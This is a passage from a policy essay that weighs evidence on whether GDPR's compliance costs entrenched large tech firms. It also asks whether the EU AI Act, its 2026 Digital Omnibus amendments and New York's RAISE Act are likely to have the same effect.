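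However, they saw the websites as a visitor from the United States would, and GDPR does not cover such visitors, so their method picks up the law's effects only where websites changed their pages for everyone. Johnson and colleagues found that three months after the deadline, mainly European websites still showed fewer vendors to EU visitors but not to American ones. Data from the American view therefore probably understate the change in Europe. Even so, both teams found that Google gained, which is reassuring because each had data the other lacked.

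### Who bore the costs

The most widely quoted figures on GDPR and profits come from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), a working paper by the Oxford economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente. It reported that companies exposed to the law lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected, while small ones lost almost twice the average share of profits. Frey told Tech Monitor that GDPR had "benefitted bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones". Amazon repeats the 8% and 2% figures on its page *GDPR's economic footprint*, where it calls for simpler rules.

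The published version, Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), found much weaker effects. It covered 276,638 companies outside the EU and compared industries that sold a lot to European consumers with industries that sold little. Across all firms, it found no significant effect on profits or sales. Among technology firms, profits were 2.1% lower for each standard deviation of extra exposure to Europe, and sales did not change. The effect was no longer significant from 2019, and one-off expenses rose while operating expenses didn't. Both findings suggest that much of the cost came from adjusting to the law.

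The results for small and large firms depend on the measure of size. When Frey and Presidente sorted companies by sales, small and large firms fared about the same. When they sorted by number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms, and when they sorted by assets, only small firms had a significant loss. They say in their abstract that smaller companies bore the main burden, but they caution in the article that their database contains too few small and unproductive firms. A company that went bankrupt because of GDPR could easily be missing from it.

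Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, compared European and American companies. Profit margins at data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at similar American firms, and small and medium-sized firms did worst. The data end in 2018, so they cover only the law's first few months, when one-off costs were highest.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied firms' use of data in seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than comparable American firms, after adjusting for differences that existed before the law. From these changes, the researchers estimated that GDPR made data 22% more expensive for the average firm, with a smaller increase for firms with more employees.

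Data is a small part of most companies' costs, so the increase in total production costs was tiny. Demirer and colleagues put it at 0.62% for software firms, 0.16% for services and 0.08% for manufacturers. Few firms would close over an extra 0.62%, although some may have been hit much harder than the average. The study also leaves out multinationals, so it can't compare a small European firm with Google or Microsoft.

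Martin and von Grafenstein reject the study partly because its results by industry are implausible. The largest gap is among manufacturers, with 40% less storage and 32% less computing, yet software and service companies depend much more on personal data. The American AI boom could also explain much of the overall gap, because AI uses a lot of cloud computing. European cloud use quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, so the 26% is a shortfall against faster American growth, not a decline.

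They also object to how the researchers calculated the cost of data. The researchers inferred it from a shift away from storage and towards computing, assuming that GDPR raises the cost of storage more. But GDPR regulates all processing of personal data, which includes computing. If the law makes both more expensive, a change in the balance between them reveals little about the cost of either. These objections seem to me strong enough to set the 22% aside.

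In these studies, small firms usually did somewhat worse than large ones, but each study has a serious weakness on this question. The pattern fits the idea that fixed costs weigh more on small companies, though it is not good evidence that those costs changed which firms dominate a market.

### The case for blaming weak enforcement

Riekeles and Ryan (2025) argue instead, in *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, that GDPR already contains the rule that would have weakened the largest platforms, but that regulators have not used it. Johnny Ryan, a privacy advocate, directs the enforcement unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

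Under GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company that collects data for one purpose may not automatically use it for an unrelated one. Riekeles and Ryan say that Meta uses information people give to one service to support other parts of its business, such as ad targeting, and that this lets a company with one dominant service build another. A startup entering the second market has no such data. If regulators had made Meta keep its services' data separate, the startup would have faced a weaker competitor.

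The enforcement record supports much of the complaint about weak enforcement. Regulators repeatedly criticised the web technology industry, but they fined no website over its use of tracking cookies until December 2020, two and a half years after GDPR began to apply. In a survey by the EU's central privacy board that year, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* that Brave, whose browser competes with Google's, made the same diagnosis in a 2020 report written by Ryan.

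Ireland matters most because Google, Meta and many other American companies have their European headquarters there. Under GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's European headquarters leads cross-border cases, so a company can influence who regulates it by choosing where to locate. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, describes how France got around this rule by using its national privacy law to fine Google and Meta itself over cookies. Google's first such fine, €100 million in December 2020, equaled about six hours of its parent company's revenue.

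A case brought by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, shows how slow the system could be. In May 2018, on the day GDPR began to apply, noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept the use of their data. Ireland's regulator proposed to accept Meta's argument that its contract with users was enough to justify personalised advertising. The other European authorities overruled the regulator, which fined Meta €390 million in January 2023. Meta later began asking European users to either consent or pay for a version without advertising.

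Regulators did act against large companies. Johnson counted 1,279 public fines by September 2022, totaling €2 billion. Most were for €10,000 or less, but the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. In May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of the company's annual revenue, and it has since fined LinkedIn €310 million and TikTok €530 million. But the Meta fine and most of the TikTok fine were for sending data outside Europe, so they did little to stop platforms from combining data across their own services.

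The EU has also tried to speed up cross-border cases. In November 2025 it adopted a regulation that generally gives authorities 15 months to complete an investigation, which they can extend by a year for complex cases. The deadlines apply only from April 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

### Would stricter enforcement help small firms?

Weak enforcement explains why the incumbents kept their data, but strict enforcement would not necessarily have helped their smaller rivals. What happened in France suggests that some kinds of strict enforcement would have hurt those rivals.

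France's regulator gave websites until 1 April 2021 to obtain explicit consent before loading tracking cookies. It had given them months of notice and had already fined Google and Amazon, so the threat of enforcement was credible. Johnson and colleagues, who were still scanning websites as a French visitor, found that vendor use fell by 3.55% in the four weeks around the deadline, while the concentration index rose by 5.9%, to about 190. That was above the 171 it reached in the week after GDPR began to apply, though three years of other changes in the industry also contributed to the difference.

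Something similar had happened in the autumn of 2020, when an advertising trade body introduced a stricter system for passing on users' consent choices. Vendor use fell by 7.1% in under three months, and the concentration index rose by 24 points. By contrast, concentration was falling in the second half of 2018, when nobody was enforcing the rules against websites. If lax enforcement favoured large vendors, one would expect concentration to have risen in that period.

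Consent rates support the same conclusion. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of a well-known company that had to ask its customers for consent again because of GDPR. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let the company share their data with third parties. A regulator who insisted on real consent everywhere would therefore cut off much of the outside data that new firms rely on, while Google and Meta could still ask their billions of existing users for consent.

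Full enforcement would also catch many ordinary companies. Six years after GDPR began to apply, nearly 80% of German firms in one survey said they had not managed to implement it fully.

Riekeles and Ryan could fairly reply that they want regulators to act against the largest companies, whereas the French deadline applied to websites in general and did nothing to separate the data inside Google. Still, they overstate their case when they write that enforcing purpose limitation alone "would effectively break up every giant US tech firm". GDPR lets a company use data for a new purpose if people consent, and a popular service can often get that consent. Riekeles and Ryan also give no example of a smaller rival that grew because a regulator restricted a platform's use of data.

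One could look for such rivals in a few cases. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites without users' voluntary consent. Legal challenges delayed the order for years, and the authority closed the case in October 2024 after Meta gave users more control. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, has required them to get consent before combining personal data across their main services. The rule doesn't apply to small firms, so it comes close to the targeted enforcement that Riekeles and Ryan want.

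If they are right, smaller advertising companies and social networks should gain share after these restrictions, especially where many users refuse to let a platform combine their data. If most users agree and the platforms keep their share, stricter enforcement of GDPR probably would not have helped competition much either. Both accounts could be true, because rules on what platforms do with their own data may help small firms even if rules on sharing data between companies hurt them. A useful study would therefore compare these cases with the French one.

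## Do the findings carry over to the AI Act and other AI laws?

Some of the findings carry over. The AI Act's heavy duties apply to far fewer companies than GDPR does and don't depend on consent, so GDPR's effects on app developers and web vendors are a poor guide to the Act's. But a small company that makes a high-risk system would face large fixed costs, and the best evidence for this is a study the European Commission paid for.

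### Where the laws differ

GDPR applies to nearly every company in Europe because nearly all of them keep personal data about customers or staff. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that at most 7,425 companies might have to register high-risk AI systems. It uses survey data showing that 13.5% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees use AI, and assumes that a third of those also develop it and that a tenth of the developers make something high-risk. The estimate leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which include many AI startups. Even if the true number is ten times as large, the AI Act's heavy duties would apply to well under 1% of Europe's companies.

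The Act is also gentler on small firms than GDPR is. GDPR caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is larger, but for small and medium-sized firms the AI Act uses whichever is smaller. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover, so a firm with €2 million in revenue risks at most €60,000, compared with €20 million under GDPR. Investors therefore have much less reason to fear a ruinous penalty. Small firms can also file simpler technical documentation and get free priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test their systems under a regulator's supervision.

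Large developers have less room to choose their regulator under the AI Act than under GDPR. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models wherever the developer is based. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes how amendments in July 2026 expanded the office's powers. National authorities still supervise most high-risk systems.

The AI Act has no consent mechanism, but a startup whose product uses personal data must also comply with GDPR and so bears the costs of both laws.

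### What carries over

The AI Act resembles GDPR most clearly in the uncertainty it creates for companies. When the European Commission asked a panel of small firms about their difficulties with the Act, 30% named doubts about its scope and rules, 18% named access to standards and guidance, and only 12% named a lack of resources. The Act's requirements are broad, and companies are waiting for technical standards that will define terms such as sufficient accuracy. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts about 35 planned standards and says that a company may need six to twelve months to implement just one. A large company has enough staff to work on several standards at once, while a startup has to work through them one at a time.

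The AI Act may also be enforced unevenly across countries, as GDPR was. Many of the first countries to name their AI regulators split the job among several bodies, and 57% of companies in another Commission survey expected fragmented supervision to be a problem. That survey had only 44 responses, and nearly half came from companies with more than 750 employees.

Buyers may again prefer big suppliers. A hospital that can't judge whether a startup's diagnostic system complies has reason to choose a well-known manufacturer, just as websites had reason to keep Google. The Act partly addresses this by requiring makers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements, before they sell it. A startup that passes an outside assessment can show customers the result. For most uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, the maker does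 the assessment itself, which is cheaper but less reassuring to customers.

### The €31 billion dispute

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to ITIF, the think tank behind the "more than 50 percent" claim about GDPR. According to his press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a small business with a high-risk product would pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of its annual profit.

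He took his numbers from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Commission. They imagined an average AI product worth €170,000 and listed the work needed to meet the Act's five main requirements. This came to 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, plus €18,300 for data, security testing and extra staff, for a total of €29,277 a year, or 17% of the product's value.

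Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe. The arithmetic supports them. Adding up the study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 gives the following totals:

| Assumptions | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Every AI system, with no credit for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
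| Every AI system, with credit for existing practice | €24.2 billion |
| Only the 10% assumed to be high-risk, with credit | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus conformity assessment | €4.4 billion |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the share of systems counted as high-risk. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen 10% arbitrarily and that sectors worth 35% of the economy were exposed. He was right that the 10% was an assumption, but the Act regulates particular uses within a sector, such as software that decides who gets into a university, rather than all of the sector's AI. Even if 35% of AI systems were high-risk, the study's method would give about €18 billion, including conformity assessment and with no deduction for existing practice, so the 35% figure doesn't justify his estimate.

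The totals also depend on how fast the AI market grows. All four rows use the higher of the study's two forecasts, and the lower one would reduce €31.3 billion to €13.6 billion. But the totals could also be too low, because €32 an hour is a low rate for engineers and Renda and colleagues left out the cost of legal advice.

### What a small firm would pay

The €400,000 figure has a better basis, though it isn't for the firm Mueller described. It is the sum of €330,050, the top estimate for setting up a quality management system and assessing one product, and €71,400 for the first year's upkeep. A quality management system is a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. An expert supplied these estimates for a 100-employee company starting from nothing. Only the upkeep would recur each year, so the 40% loss of profit would drop to about 7% after the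 first year, unless the company launched more products.

Renda and colleagues put the first-year cost for a company of 50 at €216,000 to €319,000. Their formula gives €174,000 to €247,000 for a company of seven, which Guido Appenzeller of a16z says is typical of the AI startups in its portfolio. That is at least about €25,000 per employee, compared with at most €4,000 in the company of 100. A startup of seven that makes hiring software would not have to pay outside auditors, but its cost would still be roughly €128,000 to €182,000.

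So Mueller exaggerated the amount a small firm would pay, but the study he used supports his concern about small firms better than his headline number does. That support is limited because Renda and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that half of the set-up costs were fixed. The startup would also be relieved of some of the paperwork, which would lower its costs.

According to Tech Monitor, a Commission official replied that most companies affected already had quality systems and so would not incur additional costs. But the study estimates that a 50-person company with an existing system would still pay €159,000 to €202,000 to upgrade it and bring one product to market. Mueller answered that if most existing companies did have such systems, newcomers would be at a disadvantage. This is a good point, and it also applies to the "credit for existing practice", which Renda and colleagues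 based partly on companies' experience with GDPR. A new company won't have that experience.

They also wrote that the set-up cost "may deter new entrants from developing high-risk AI systems" but would affect existing companies less. They compared this to GDPR's effect on some foreign firms, and warned against overstating it. They expected competition to push compliance costs down over the long run until small and large firms paid similar proportions. They offered no data for that prediction, and GDPR's record gives it only mixed support.

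### Newer estimates

Cost estimates from 2025 and 2026 still differ. Commission staff continue to use the original official range of €100 million to €500 million a year for makers of high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification. According to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. It puts the cost of cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion, which would make the AI Act a small part of Europe's digital compliance costs.

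The Commission also estimated that costs would rise by 34% if the high-risk rules applied before the standards were ready. This average comes from a survey in which 40% of respondents gave no figure, and it is accurate only if those respondents expected no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57% and the extra cost from €68–204 million a year to roughly €113–340 million.

All of these are forecasts, because the main high-risk duties do not apply yet, and they cover only cost. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the 2021 study for this, because a total compliance cost does not show whether small firms are harmed disproportionately or whether costs are passed on to customers. A total of €4 billion or €31 billion would therefore not show that the AI Act entrenches incumbents.

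### How EU officials defend the laws

Officials have defended both GDPR and the AI Act as a single set of rules that replaces divergent national ones. When the Commission proposed GDPR in 2012, it said that a single law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, presented the AI Act as one set of rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones when she spoke in Paris on 11 February 2025, at the summit where Vance attacked European regulation.

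This argument is strong for small companies, which can't afford a lawyer in each country where they want to sell. But it depends on national regulators applying the single law in the same way. It also covers only the savings from having a single law. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission had calculated GDPR's savings from harmonisation but not what companies would spend to comply.

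The second defence is that regulation builds trust. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said "Trust is a must, not a nice to have" when she presented the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In the 2026 debate over changing GDPR, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise asked for legal certainty "while maintaining trust and a high level of protection". If customers avoid AI from companies they don't know, a credible law could help newcomers most. Mueller told Tech Monitor that there was no evidence of such a trust gap, and the officials offered none in these statements.

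The most direct defence against the comparison with GDPR is that the AI Act is narrow in scope. The official who replied to Mueller in 2021 told Tech Monitor that Mueller had overlooked the most important point, that the proposal "applies only to high-risk AI applications". This was true of the heavy duties in the first draft, but Parliament and the Council later added rules for general-purpose models and a duty on every company using AI to ensure that its staff understand it well enough.

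### The Draghi report

Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which the Commission requested, gave critics of GDPR and the AI Act authoritative support. Draghi calls the aims of both commendable, but warns that the laws' complexity and overlap could hold back European AI developers. He complains that countries apply GDPR differently, and criticises the AI Act's extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

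He also makes the entrenchment argument, writing that the burden of EU technology rules means only larger companies, often from outside Europe, can afford to comply, while young ones may decide not to operate in the EU at all. He makes this judgement about EU technology law as a whole and doesn't separate out the AI Act's contribution, which could hardly have been measured a month after the Act entered into force.

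In September 2025, Draghi went further and called for a radical simplification of GDPR and a pause in the AI Act's high-risk stage. He said GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20%. That figure closely matches the estimate from Demirer and colleagues' cloud-computing study, whose method has serious problems.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus two months later, on 19 November 2025. In June 2026 the European Parliament announced that it had approved the AI part by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*AI Act*, 2026), and the Council adopted the text on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to the National Law Review, the deadline for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law also eases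 requirements for some smaller businesses and adds bans, including one on tools that create fake nude images of people.

The GDPR part is still under negotiation. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council rejected the narrower definition of personal data that the Commission had wanted. It supported clearer legal grounds for training AI on personal data, and would let websites measure their audiences without asking for consent. Talks between the institutions can't start until Parliament also has a position. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described its political groups as still far apart. On 19 November a coalition of rights groups urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to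 simplification, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

One could read the retreat as an admission that the critics were right about incumbents. The Commission's reasons were mostly different. It wanted to lower costs and make Europe more competitive, and it postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and many national regulators weren't ready. Of the €297–433 million a year that it expected the AI changes to save, only €2.5 million came from extending small-firm privileges to somewhat larger companies. More than half came from lifting the staff-training duty, which applied to companies of every size. (It put no figure on simpler quality management for small firms.)

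Business groups disagree about how much they have gained. The German AI Association, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, welcomes the AI changes as relief for startups and small firms. Larger companies have been less satisfied. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports complaints from the chemicals company INEOS and the lobby group BusinessEurope that the EU removes rules badly and slowly.

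Digital rights groups expect Big Tech to benefit from looser European rules. The privacy group noyb reviewed more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the privacy rules and, in its *Ranking*, graded members of Parliament by whether they fight for privacy or for Big Tech. The groups have a strong case on AI training, because easier use of personal data helps most the companies that already have a lot of it, such as Meta. The Council's plan for audience measurement could instead help small analytics companies, since they would no longer need each visitor's permission. The delay to the high-risk rules probably also helps newcomers more than companies that have already paid to comply. Relaxing European rules can therefore strengthen or weaken incumbents, depending on the rule.

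### Laws that exempt small firms

If fixed costs are the problem, lawmakers can exempt the firms that can't afford them. Appenzeller and Perault proposed this for a16z in May 2025, with a threshold based on revenue. The AI Act instead puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Appenzeller and Perault object that computers get faster, so a limit that covers only the largest companies today will cover startups later. Limits based on training cost are also hard to apply, because developers increasingly build on each other's models. If one company spends $10 million refining a model that cost another $40 million to train, a regulator can't easily say whether the new model cost $10 million or $50 million.

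These objections are sensible, but their suggested cutoffs are extremely high. They mention $100 billion, which would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and $550 billion, which would also have exempted Google, Microsoft and Meta if applied to revenue. They consider the $5 million cutoff in a Colorado proposal far too low. A revenue test also ignores what a model can do, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product on sale would be exempt even if its model were very dangerous.

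New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, falls between these extremes. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that large developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If compliance cost each of these developers $5 million a year, a startup would pay nothing, a developer with just over $500 million in revenue would pay about 1% of it, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.01%. The argument from GDPR is much weaker for a law like this, because GDPR has only narrow exemptions for small firms. The RAISE Act would still put companies just over the threshold at a modest disadvantage, and they may be the ones best placed to challenge the leaders.

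Defenders of the argument can reply that companies subject to the law will pass some of their costs on to others. Renda and colleagues themselves assumed that developers, the businesses that deploy AI and end users would eventually share the costs equally. If model developers raise their prices, every startup that builds on their models pays more. But large customers also pay more, roughly in proportion to use, so the increase doesn't give anyone much of an advantage. In the example above, the largest developer would need to raise its prices by only 0.01% to recover the whole sum.

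Duties passed down the AI supply chain matter more than prices. A startup that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is the maker of a high-risk system under the AI Act, and it needs technical information from the model's developer to comply. According to *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, makers of such systems have particular trouble getting this information when they use open-source models. They may switch to a large commercial supplier that provides it. Exempting small model developers would not prevent this, and could make it worse if exempt developers produced less documentation.

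American state laws that regulate the use of AI raise the same problem. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that a third of small business owners said they would scale back their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. What owners tell a lobby group is weak evidence of how they will act. Still, these rules can apply to ordinary companies that only use AI, so they resemble GDPR more closely than the RAISE Act does.
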